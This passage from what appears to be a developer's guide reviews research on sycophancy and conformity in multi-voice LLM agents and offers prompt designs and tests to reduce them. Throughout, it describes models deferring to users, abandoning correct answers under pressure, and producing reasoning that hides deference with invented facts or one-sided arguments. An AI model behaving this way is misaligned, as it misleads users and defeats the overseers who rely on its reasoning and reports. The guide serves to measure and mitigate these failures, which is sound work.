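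Attributing the opinion to someone else reduces sycophancy less than the plain instruction does. In a separate comparison, Dubois and colleagues found that changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the estimate from 1.42 to 1.19, while the plain instruction lowered it to 0.73. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more noticeable effect of wording: seven small models were on average 13.6% more sycophantic in response to "I believe" than to "they believe".

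Who the other person is also matters. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, models accepted a false claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than from the user, but far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work. A developer who rewrites "I think the belt is fine" as "a mechanic thinks the belt is fine" is inventing evidence, and the model will probably be more likely to accept the claim.

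Telling a model that the user won't see its answer doesn't seem to help. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. A developer therefore gains little by telling the judge that its verdict is private if the judge still reads the user's opinion.

Recasting only the most emphatic claims isn't safe either. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy as users sounded more certain, but *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse with five reasoning models answering questions about images. On average, the models gave a sycophantic answer 58% of the time when the user simply stated the wrong answer, and 24% of the time when the user expressed conviction. A model may treat a bare statement as information and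 a declaration of certainty as opinion. The questions in this experiment had correct answers, which may also explain the difference.

For an agent with several voices, recasting can be an extra call before the draft:

```
CALL 0: SORT THE MESSAGE
Receives: the user's message
"Split this message into three parts.
QUESTION: what the user needs to know or decide,
worded so that it favours no answer.
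FACTS: everything the user reports. Keep impressions,
but mark them as impressions.
VIEW: what the user believes, wants or has done,
in one sentence."
```

For the used car, the question becomes "Should the buyer pay for a mechanic's inspection before buying this car?" The facts include its age, its price and the buyer's impression that the seller is honest. The view is that the buyer can skip the inspection. As in the earlier separate-call prompts, the view goes to the user's advocate but not to the draft call.

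Recasting the question doesn't remove every trace of the user's opinion. A user who wants to skip the inspection will mention the complete service book and may leave out the noise from the gearbox. Dubois and colleagues warn that recasting can also change the user's meaning. The final reply should therefore repeat the recast question so the user can correct it.

### Showing both cases side by side

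The user's opinion comes back when the judge reads the advocate's case, and how the program presents that case affects how easily the judge accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected eight models' answers to multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. They then gave the first model the same arguments in two settings. In one, the model had already answered, and a user replied with the other model's full reasoning. In the other, the model received both answers together and chose the more accurate one.

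Whenever the original answer was wrong, the challenging answer was right. The table shows how often models switched to the challenging answer. The averages cover all eight models.

| Model | Gave up a right answer: rebuttal | Gave up a right answer: side by side | Corrected a wrong answer: rebuttal | Corrected a wrong answer: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
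| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models switched less often when they saw the answers side by side, but GPT-4o mini switched more often.

Side-by-side presentation reduced good changes as well as bad ones. Kim and Khashabi subtract the rate of bad changes from the rate of good ones and report a better "correction rate" for side-by-side comparison, 24.6 points against 21.1 after a rebuttal. But the models in their test started out right in about half the disagreements. With that mix, the average rates give a very small gain in final accuracy, from about 61% after a rebuttal to about 62% side by side.

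Side-by-side presentation helps more when the user is usually wrong, because the model then has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If the model starts out right in 90% of disagreements and the average rates stay the same, it ends up right in 56% after a rebuttal and 68% when the answers are shown side by side. That is less damage, but in this example the judge would still do better to ignore the user and keep every first answer. An agent that answers questions the model knows well therefore needs strong grounds to overturn the draft.

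The wording of the rebuttal had an even larger effect than the setting. A casual "The answer should be C", without any reasoning, persuaded the models 84.5% of the time. A formal rebuttal persuaded them 56.1% of the time with full reasoning and 24.1% with the answer alone. The formal versions also reminded the model to consider its own earlier analysis, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the judge should read the advocate's argument and not the user's original message.

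### When the judge can recognise the user's side

In their side-by-side setting, Kim and Khashabi did not tell the model that either answer came from a user. A passage headed "User's advocate" shows the judge which argument the user favors, so some of the benefit of presenting the arguments together may disappear.

The program can give the cases neutral names, such as Case 1 and Case 2, and put them in random order. It can still tell the judge that all the writers were instructed to argue their side, but it shouldn't reveal which case is the user's. The draft, with its reasons, should appear as a separate case.

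Titles can bias the judge in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues tested models on prompts in which the user and another source supported different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer sided with the source more often when the prompt presented it as more trustworthy. A devil's advocate called "senior mechanic" might therefore win because of its title. Leaving titles out is safer unless they describe a real source.

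Neutral names can't always hide the user's side, because the judge may need a fact that reveals it. For example, only the buyer has reason to mention that another buyer is coming tonight. A developer can measure how much knowing the user's side affects the verdict by giving the judge the same cases three times: once without saying whose they are, once saying that Case 1 is the user's, and once saying that Case 2 is. The arguments stay the same, so any consistent difference between the verdicts comes from the label.

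A developer can generate the reply to the user in a separate call that receives the verdict and the user's view, so that the reply can address the user's reasons. Isley and colleagues' rewrites suggest that the developer can make the tone warmer at this stage without changing the verdict.

### Adding a sceptical voice

A devil's advocate may end up on the user's side, so protecting the answer from the user's opinion takes a different role, one that questions unsupported claims, including the user's. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a steering experiment that provides the most direct evidence that a sceptical role reduces sycophancy.

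They took directions for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge from other researchers, who had found them by comparing a model's activations while it played each role with its activations as an ordinary assistant. For comparison, they built a correction specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. They then steered two models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, on 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user stated an opinion, and the model had to choose between an answer that matched it and one that didn't.

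Averaged across the three roles, steering had 68% of the purpose-built correction's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The effect was measured in the log odds that the model picks the answer that agrees with the user. Before steering, Qwen's log odds averaged 3.0, or odds of about 20 to 1.

The answers the models actually preferred give a different picture:

| Steering | Drop in agreement, Gemma | Drop in agreement, Qwen |
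|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built correction | 8.9 points | 20.9 points |
| Skeptic | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | 8.7 | 16.6 |
| Judge | 9.3 | 4.4 |

By this measure, the roles did slightly better than the purpose-built correction on Gemma, but had only 62% of the correction's effect on Qwen. The Judge direction made Qwen much less confident in the answer that agreed with the user, but didn't often change which answer it preferred.

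The controls on Qwen are also weak. Ten random directions of the same strength lowered its log odds by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.93 for the three roles, and the random results varied widely. Part of the roles' effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Random directions had little effect on Gemma, so the evidence for the roles is stronger there.

A role's name also didn't reliably predict how steering towards it would affect sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in both models using the Contrarian and Scientist directions, but they had to steer Gemma towards these roles and Qwen away from them. They left both roles out of their main averages.

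To check that the steered model didn't simply contradict everything, they gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It gave the correct fact all 16 times with the Skeptic and Judge directions, and 13 times with Devil's Advocate, where the other three replies were unclear. An AI reviewer graded shortened replies and was not blind to which direction had produced each one. Even a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true error rate of about 17%, so the check only rules out a model that often contradicts claims regardless of whether they are true.

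Buchan's results suggest that this concern is real. Steering Llama-3-8B away from agreement cut its agreement by 89% on topics where it had agreed with both sides. But it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% to 20%, depending on the analysis. Buchan would have missed this side effect by testing only false statements.

Steering changes the activations of the model that gives the answer, at every point in the text, while a prompted sceptic only writes an argument, which a judge with ordinary activations then weighs. The sceptic may also fail to keep its role, as Dietrich's critical voice did when statements looked plausible. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a commercial model through its provider usually don't have. The experiment is therefore a reason to test a prompted sceptic, but it isn't evidence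 that one works.

A sceptic that always opposes the user would make the agent contrarian. A better instruction would be something like "For each claim in any of the cases, say what supports it. If the only support is that someone believes it, give it no weight." This also applies to the draft, and lets the user change the answer by supplying a fact.

### Auditing an answer that may have given way

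Another option is to let the model answer and then have an auditor look for signs of deference. Pucci and Ranaldi (2025), in *Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent*, tested a system called X-Agent that works as follows:

1. **Finding cases.** The researchers ask a model each question plainly and again with a user's view added. They keep cases where the answer changes to match the view.
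2. **Questioning.** An auditor asks the model what evidence supports its answer, what it assumes, what else could be true and whether it is merely repeating the user. After three rounds, the auditor gives its own answer.
3. **Explaining.** In two further rounds, the auditor reads the exchange, identifies where the model deferred and writes a corrected answer with reasons. In one version it can also search documents or the web.

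The auditor was Qwen3-32B. Pucci and Ranaldi report these accuracies, averaged across datasets:

| Model audited | No user view | With user view | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 46.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 51.7% | 72.0% |
| R1-Llama-3-8B | 83.6% | 55.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 59.9% | 84.7% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 59.9% | 88.0% |

The recovery is large, but the test cases favour the auditor. The headline results come from questions on which the model had already followed the user, so the auditor had many errors to fix and few good answers it could make worse. Pucci and Ranaldi also report gains on the full question sets, which is more encouraging, but the views added to those questions were also wrong or one-sided. An auditor that automatically rejected the user's view could therefore do well on the whole test.

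The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the selection. If a model had adopted a wrong answer in every selected case, its accuracy before the audit should have been near zero, not 46% to 60%. The researchers acknowledge that the selection may include false positives, which could explain some of the difference.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing deference. Four of the five models ended up more accurate than they were without any user view, and the auditor, which was four times the size of the 8B models, may have been more accurate to begin with. Asking the auditor the neutral question directly would show how much the questioning adds.

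Pucci and Ranaldi also count 94% to 97% of sycophantic answers as corrected. An answer counts as corrected if it no longer follows the user's opinion, so a switch to a different wrong answer would also count.

An agent that already has a neutral draft can run an audit that takes less compute. If the judge's verdict matches the draft, the user's view hasn't changed the answer. If it doesn't, the program can use another model call to identify which fact or argument justifies the change, and to check whether that reason would still hold if the opposite party had given it. If the audit finds no such reason, the program restores the draft. Nobody has tested this version. It can't fix a draft that was already wrong, so any test should also count the helpful changes it blocks.

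### Reasoning that disguises agreement

An auditor that reads the judge's explanation can catch sycophancy only if it shows in the text. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that it often doesn't. They tested six models on about 3,000 questions that have a correct answer and 3,000 that don't. Each prompt contained no hint, a suggestion from the user, or one from "a Stanford professor", and the model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

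Reasoning usually made the models less likely to switch to the user's wrong answer. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, Qwen-2.5-7B switched 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it, while o3-mini's rate fell from 5.5% to 1.3%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often with reasoning, 17% of the time compared with 8% without it. The professor's suggestion usually had a stronger effect than the user's.

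When reasoning ended in a sycophantic answer, it could make that answer look better supported. On questions with correct answers, the most common pattern was for the reasoning to support another answer or none, then suddenly conclude with the user's. Some models also made calculation errors or invented facts that led to the user's answer. On questions without correct answers, the reasoning typically listed the advantages of the user's option and left out its drawbacks.

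Even when reasoning had corrected a sycophantic answer, the text most often neither mentioned the user's suggestion nor gave it extra attention. So when reasoning doesn't mention the user, an auditor can't assume that it is independent or that it is sycophantic.

A user's advocate makes this problem worse, because a judge that leans towards the user can adopt the advocate's one-sided case as its own explanation. The auditor should ignore one-sidedness in the advocate's text and look for it in the judge's. It can check whether the judge answered the strongest point against its verdict. For example, if the judge recommends skipping the inspection without mentioning repair costs, the auditor should send the verdict back.

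The judge also needs enough space to reason before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how much a model can write before answering affects whether it responds to pushback by correcting itself or by giving in. With enough space, even an objection that contains no information can prompt the model to check its work. In arithmetic, Huang and Zhang saw one model recalculate under pressure and correct itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any calculation. Limiting output to save a few tokens could therefore make the agent more sycophantic.

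Letting the judge see the draft's reasoning may also help. When Islam and colleagues gave models back the reasoning they had written before any pressure, 79.2% of their sycophantic answers on a set of visual maths problems became correct again. But the researchers tested only questions the models had first answered correctly, so the restored reasoning was good. Huang and Zhang found that a worked solution placed in the conversation can protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. On the moral stories, filler that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the protection of a real explanation. The draft's reasoning therefore makes the judge less likely to change its answer, even when that answer is wrong. Voices can cause a similar problem by deferring to each other, a tendency that *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) links to premature agreement in debates.

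### Testing the remedies with the advocate present

None of these experiments tested a remedy with a user's advocate present. Dubois and colleagues recast questions for a model that answered alone. Kim and Khashabi compared opposing arguments but assigned no voice to defend the user. Kelkar and colleagues steered one model without any debate, X-Agent questioned a model's answer without an advocate for the user, and Feng and colleagues studied a single line of reasoning. The neutral case names, the sceptic's instruction and the cheaper audit are reasonable but untested inferences from this work.

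Each remedy could also work differently when the agent includes an advocate. Recasting removes the user's opinion from the draft, but the advocate puts it back into the judge's input with better arguments than the user gave. A sceptic might cancel out the advocate, in which case the developer would be paying for two voices that don't affect the answer.

A developer can measure this by running the same questions through three agents: one without a user's advocate, one with a labelled advocate and one whose advocate's case has a neutral name. In half the questions the draft is wrong and the user has a good reason for the right answer. In the other half the draft is right and the user has only an opinion. Suppose 100 questions give these results:

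| Agent | Wrong drafts corrected (of 50) | Right drafts abandoned (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No user's advocate | 20 | 5 |
| Labelled advocate | 30 | 15 |
| Advocate with a neutral name | 28 | 7 |

The labelled advocate adds ten corrections and ten new errors, so the extra call leaves accuracy unchanged. With a neutral name, the advocate adds eight corrections and two new errors. A developer who compared only the first two agents would have dropped the advocate, even though the problem was its label.

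## Running the exchange without spreading or hardening errors

When the voices reply to each other, each reply can correct a wrong answer or change a right one to a wrong one. A voice shows *conformity* when it adopts another voice's answer just because that voice stated it, even though nothing has shown the answer to be right. In the opposite failure, the voices never change their answers, so early errors remain.

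Suppose the draft recommends that the car buyer get the inspection because a gearbox repair could cost €2,500, and the user's advocate replies that the service book is complete. If the next passage begins "On reflection, that is a fair point" and recommends skipping the inspection, the voice has conformed, because the service book was part of the background from the start and doesn't rule out a worn gearbox. A voice that never changes its position is harder to spot because it can sound open-minded. It may thank the advocate, add a sentence about the service book and repeat its recommendation. Repeating it is fine if the advocate offered nothing new, but not if the advocate pointed to an invoice for a new gearbox.

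An assigned advocate is supposed to keep its side, so the only question is whether it concedes sound points. The two failures matter most in voices that are free to change their answers, and most experiments on these failures used debaters with that freedom.

### Voices that argue and never move

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured what models say about each other's arguments separately from what happens to their answers. Models in groups of two or three answered 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each model first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph of reasons. The models in each group then replied to each other for four or five turns.

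At each turn, a model received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone. With each reply, it restated its own answer and reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering. The table gives the results for pairs.

| Models in the pair | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Answer changed in a turn, all tones |
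|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Two models from one family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Models from different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Tone greatly affected how much the models said they agreed. Their replies mostly matched these reports, since another model that read the text without the labels chose the same level of agreement in 82% to 92% of cases. But across all the pairs and trios, a model's last answer was the same as its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

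A debate transcript can be misleading. The one about university education reads like a real argument, but the two models never disagreed about the answer. Both had chosen "completely disagree" before the debate began. Under the hostile instruction, one model attacked two of the other's reasons. The other accepted both corrections, then called its stance "fortified rather than weakened".

That example also suggests a weakness in the headline figure. Even without a tone instruction, the models strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, which left little to resolve in many of the debates. Because the questions have no correct answer, a model that keeps its answer isn't necessarily making a mistake.

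In a follow-up experiment to address the lack of disagreement, Qian ran 300 exchanges between models from different developers and privately told one model to oppose whatever the other had just concluded. The models that met this opposition reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%. But they changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when nobody forced the disagreement, a difference of about four exchanges. Liang and colleagues had blamed degeneration of thought on models reflecting alone, but a model can apparently keep its answer just as firmly when talking with another model.

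Stating an answer may help make a model stick to it. Qian measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the option it had chosen. The probability was 45.9% with only the question in context and 93.0% once the model's first answer was included, and later objections barely changed it. The jump probably overstates the effect of commitment, because the model reasoned before writing its first answer, but Qian measured the probabilities with reasoning switched off. Objections did weaken the model's support for its reasons. After an objection, its most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases.

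When the model did change its answer, it had usually conceded openly. In all 16 sampled turns in which a copy of GPT-5.6 Terra strongly agreed with an objection to its position, it also switched its answer. The model wrote the agreement label and the new answer together, so the label can't be used to predict switches, but a developer can use it to find them.

A model can change its answer when another model raises a consideration that its own reasoning left out. Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", but switched to "morally acceptable" after another model objected that people ordinarily take the survey question to be about real relationships and whether they are acceptable. Qian suggests that such omissions are rare when every voice has the same prompt and knowledge. Qian therefore recommends giving the voices different information or tools, though the experiment didn't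 test that advice.

The results for copies are the most relevant to an agent built on one model. Under the hostile instruction, 71.3% of the copies' replies leaned towards agreement and only 12.0% leaned against. A hostile tone mostly produces agreement with reservations, so a developer who wants opposition should assign a side.

### Voices that give up right answers

Debates about questions with correct answers have shown the opposite failure. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested Du and colleagues' form of debate on groups of three small models that revised their answers twice. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote on the last ones, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeating everything five times. These are the results for three copies of the same model, before and after the debate:

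| Model | Commonsense questions | Exam questions | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Many of these changes are within the margin of error. But Wynn and colleagues also tested seven mixed groups, making ten in total. After debating, all ten did worse on the commonsense questions, seven of the ten did worse on the exam questions, and four did worse on the maths problems. Groups with a majority of stronger models sometimes did worse too. Two copies of GPT-4o mini with one copy of Mistral-7B lost about two points on both the commonsense and the exam questions.

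Individual answers show both failures. Most debaters who started out wrong stayed wrong, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Debaters were most likely to abandon a right answer when no one else in the group shared it. This suggests social pressure, but question difficulty could produce the same pattern, because on a hard question a model is more likely to be the only one with the right answer and may also be less confident in it.

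Wynn and colleagues then told the debaters to maximise a payoff they would receive for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them, so telling the voices to care about being right is not enough to prevent such changes.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why models kept their answers in Qian's and gave them up in Wynn and colleagues'. Qian's models were newer, reasoned at length and debated questions of opinion. The prompts also encouraged opposite behavior. Wynn and colleagues presented the other answers as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer, while Qian told the models that their position could stay the same and that they shouldn't change it merely because someone had asked them to report it. A developer who sees either failure should check the wording of the prompts before adding more viewpoints.

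### Measuring and adjusting how readily voices agree

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* offers three measures of conformity in a debate:

- **Disagreement collapse rate:** among debates that start with a disagreement and at least one right answer, the share that don't end with everyone right.
- **Negative agreement rate:** how often a debater gives up a right answer while the group disagrees.
- **Sycophancy score:** a rating from 0 to 100, given by another model, of how far a debater echoes the others without reasoning independently.

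The name "collapse rate" is misleading because the measure also counts questions where the right voice keeps its answer but fails to persuade the other. Suppose two voices disagree on 100 questions and one of them is right each time. After the debate, both are right on 40 questions, both are wrong on 35, and they still disagree on 25. The collapse rate is 60%, but the right voice switched to a wrong answer on only 35 questions. Developers should count the 35 and the 25 separately because they need opposite remedies.

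Across debates on commonsense questions, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.90. The researchers conclude that when debaters abandon right answers, it is mostly because they are echoing others. But the rater could see the answers change and may have scored a change as echoing for that reason, so the two measures are probably less independent than they look.

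The researchers also tried to control conformity with eight prompts. These ranged from a "peacemaker", which had to please the other debaters even at the expense of accuracy, to a "troublemaker", which had to put accuracy first and not adjust its views to please anyone. Despite the name, the troublemaker's instructions called for independence rather than stubbornness.

They recommend mixing agreeable and independent debaters, but the evidence for the mixture is weak. With two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy on the commonsense questions was 83.6% without any of these prompts, 83.9% with the best of 45 combinations and 82.0% with two peacemakers. The best combination's gain was about three questions out of roughly 1,200, which could easily be luck with 45 combinations tested. When Qwen debated Llama-3.3-70B, the best pair was two troublemakers, at 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without the prompts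 and 79.0% for the worst pair. In one set of three-way debates, a peacemaker did best alongside troublemakers. The safest conclusion is that the voices should not all be agreeable.

### A model against its own counterargument

When a model plays devil's advocate to itself, it writes both the answer and the argument that puts pressure on it. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and 2,052 exam questions. Each model first wrote an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option, then answered the question normally in a new session. If the model answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument, without claiming that anyone disagreed with it, and asked again.

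One version of the prompt gave no author for the argument, and the other attributed it to the model itself in an earlier session. The table shows how often each model gave up its right answer.

| Model | Argument without an author | Argument labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
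| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Even the steadiest model abandoned about one in six of its correct answers. The label made every model less steady, by an average of 7.1 points. This is a concern for single-script deliberation, where the advocate's case is plainly part of the model's own output. A program that uses separate calls can leave out phrases such as "your earlier argument".

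Averaged across the models, the rate also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a model can check the steps, to 80.8% in moral disputes. Argument length had little effect on average.

Some of these changes may not be due to the argument. Huang and Zhang had found that some models change their answers just because they are asked again, and this experiment had no condition that tested for that. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes. They didn't test whether a good argument would correct a wrong answer, so a low rate in the table could mean that a model can tell good arguments from bad ones or that it rarely changes its answer, whatever the argument.

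Phrases such as "you are right" and "upon reconsideration" were about six times as common when the model changed its answer as when it kept it. Replies that kept the answer were longer, at about 1,800 characters compared with 1,150, and more often included phrases such as "I disagree". First answers with many hedges were more likely to change later. A developer can search transcripts for short replies with concession phrases such as "you are right" and check whether they include any new reason.

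Using a stronger model doesn't remove the danger. The three steadiest models also wrote the false arguments that most often changed other models' answers, and GPT-5.1 wrote about a quarter of the most effective ones. When one strong model plays every role, it has to resist its own very persuasive false arguments.

### When another round lowers accuracy

Whether an exchange helps depends on how many wrong voices it corrects compared with how many correct voices it leads into error. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing groups of models with single models at equal cost, turns this comparison into a threshold.

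Let *p* be the share of voices that are right before a round. In each round, a wrong voice becomes right with probability *a*, and a right voice becomes wrong with probability *b*. The wrong voices make up 1 − *p* of the total, so the round adds *a*(1 − *p*) to the share that is right. It also removes *bp*. The change is therefore

*a*(1 − *p*) − *bp* = *a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*

This is negative whenever

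*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, so that a wrong voice is twice as likely to become right as a right voice is to become wrong. The threshold is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If 80% of the voices start out right, the round corrects 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 of all voices and makes 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08 wrong. Accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.76 because there were four times as many right voices as wrong ones.

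This is the rule about fixing and spoiling answers from the discussion of reasoning models, applied to one round. Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and the threshold by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.7, so accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.73 and then 0.71. A group that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.55 and then 0.585. If *a* and *b* stay the same, a long enough debate ends near 0.67 whatever the starting accuracy.

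In Liu and colleagues' exchanges among copies of Qwen3-4B, about half the answers were right at the start. The changes they reported imply that the threshold at which an exchange starts to do harm was roughly 0.6 after ordinary training and 0.8 after self-debate training. Training a model to assess arguments can therefore raise this threshold.

The formula assumes that *a* and *b* don't depend on what the other voices answered. Wynn and colleagues' results suggest that they do, since a voice with the right answer abandoned it most often when no other voice shared it. The formula also gives the accuracy of the average voice, while a developer usually cares about the accuracy of the final answer. If three voices are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If the exchange makes them unanimous and 76% accurate, the vote's accuracy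 falls to 76%, a loss of about 14 points. Voices on the same weights don't make independent errors, so the real loss would be smaller, but it could still be larger than the four points the formula shows.

To estimate *a* and *b*, a developer needs questions with known answers and a record of every voice's answer before and after each round. Then *a* is the share of wrong answers that became right, and *b* is the share of right answers that became wrong. It makes sense to estimate them separately for easy and hard questions.

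### Why agreement is weak evidence

How far a developer should trust an answer that every voice supports after an exchange depends on how many separate opinions are behind it. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) estimate that number from the spread of the answers. The name refers to an old finding that people each contribute less as their team grows.

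Their measure is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the answers in bits, a standard measure of variety. Five different answers count as 5, five identical answers count as 1, and a four-to-one split counts as about 1.65.

Five copies of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, counted as only 1.02 independent copies after debating hard exam questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to answers that already matched before the debate, so the debate probably didn't cause most of it. The model got 87.2% of the questions right by itself, so its copies often agreed because they were correct. But a developer still can't treat five matching answers as five separate confirmations.

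On difficult maths problems with open answers, the exchange itself reduced variety. Thirty copies of the older Qwen2.5-7B had the variety of about 6 when each revised its own work alone, but only 1.8 when they read each other's answers. Accuracy rose from about 10% by similar amounts, 18.2 points when revising alone and 16.4 points with debate. Revising after reading irrelevant answers to other problems kept about as much variety as revising alone. The researchers conclude that the gain came from looking at the problem again, not from what the other copies wrote.

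Combining Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the ceiling on a large team's count from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the exam questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the maths. Both new ceilings are still far below the number of models in the team.

The measure can't distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on an error. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) could make that distinction because its groups were solving the Wason card task, which has a correct answer. Shao replaced each participant in 100 recorded human discussions with a model that started from that person's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. When DeepSeek's V4 Flash replaced the people in those groups, 85% did in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

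Shao then replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic of the puzzle the same. In reasoning mode, agreement stayed almost total, but its meaning changed completely:

| Puzzle, reasoning mode | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Did not fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Reworded | 24.7% | 74.0% | 1.3% |

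The level of agreement alone would have given no warning that most of the answers were now wrong. The new wording also made the rule less natural, which may have made the puzzle harder, but a useful warning sign should respond to that added difficulty.

Hiding the other participants' messages cut full agreement on the original puzzle from 87% to 31% in chat mode, so the models had mostly been following each other. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100% to 91%. Those models reached the same answer without reading anyone else's, so calling them separately would not have made them much more independent.

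Debate can turn scattered errors into unanimous ones while barely changing the average score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that all five copies of a small Llama model agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of exam questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

### First answers and speaking order

The voices should therefore write their first answers privately, and the program should store them before sharing anything. Shao's chat-mode result shows how much agreement can come from reading the other voices' answers. If four of five first answers match and all five match after the exchange, the agent should report the original four-to-one split as its measure of agreement. The fifth voice's change adds support only if it came with a reason.

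The drawback of private answers is that stating an answer seems to make a model less likely to change it, as Qian's probabilities suggest. In separate-call debate, the program can reduce this problem by giving the final decision to a new call, which has not yet answered. It should present the stored answers as numbered cases and avoid telling the model that it wrote any of them, since Nikeghbal and colleagues found that this label makes even a false argument more persuasive.

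If the voices speak in turn, the exchange can show *first-speaker bias*, a tendency to end with whatever answer came first. None of these experiments compared speaking orders directly, but Qian's result gives a reason to expect the bias in a single script, where the draft comes first and the judge continues the same text. With separate calls, the developer can avoid the problem by having all the voices write at the same time. In a single script, the developer can move the draft to the end, so that the model writes the case for each option before committing to one. Each case then has to support a named option, because there is no draft yet to attack.

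To test for first-speaker bias, the developer can run each question twice, reversing the order of the cases the second time, and count how often the final answer changes. Answers also vary from run to run, so the developer should repeat some questions in the same order too. If 18 of 100 answers change when the order is reversed and 6 of 100 change when it stays the same, the order probably affects about 12 of the 100.

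### Number of rounds and when to stop

The earlier advice to allow at most one exchange still holds. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* found that debaters were least sycophantic in the first round and less willing to defend right answers later, and it recommends a limit of two or three rounds. Wynn and colleagues also found that debaters abandoned more right answers in the second round than in the first. The threshold is another reason to be stricter with a strong model, because each further round pulls its accuracy closer to the same lower level.

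An exchange with more voices should run for fewer rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that the pressure to conform depends on the number of other answers a voice reads per round, multiplied by the number of rounds. If a dissenting voice has probability α of adopting a majority answer each time it reads one, and reads *k* others in each of *t* rounds, about (1 − α)^(*kt*) of the original disagreement remains. With α at 0.1, reading two others for three rounds leaves 0.9⁶, or 53%. On the maths problems, teams whose members read four others for three rounds agreed about as much by the end as teams whose members read two others for six. The rule was less accurate with only one round.

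Agreement is a poor signal for stopping, at least if the program takes it to mean the answer is right. But stopping at agreement doesn't produce false agreement. When Shao ran every discussion to a fixed limit instead of ending it at the first consensus, full agreement barely changed, rising from 86% to 87% in chat mode and from 96% to 100% in reasoning mode, so letting the voices continue after they agree mostly wastes tokens.

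A better rule looks at whether the last round added a reason. For voices that may change their answers, the developer could use an instruction like this:

```
EXCHANGE TURN
Receives: question, background, the numbered cases
"Take Case {number}. Name the strongest point against it
in the other cases.
Say whether that point is a fact, calculation or step
that Case {number} lacks, or only a different conclusion.
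Change the answer only if the case lacked something
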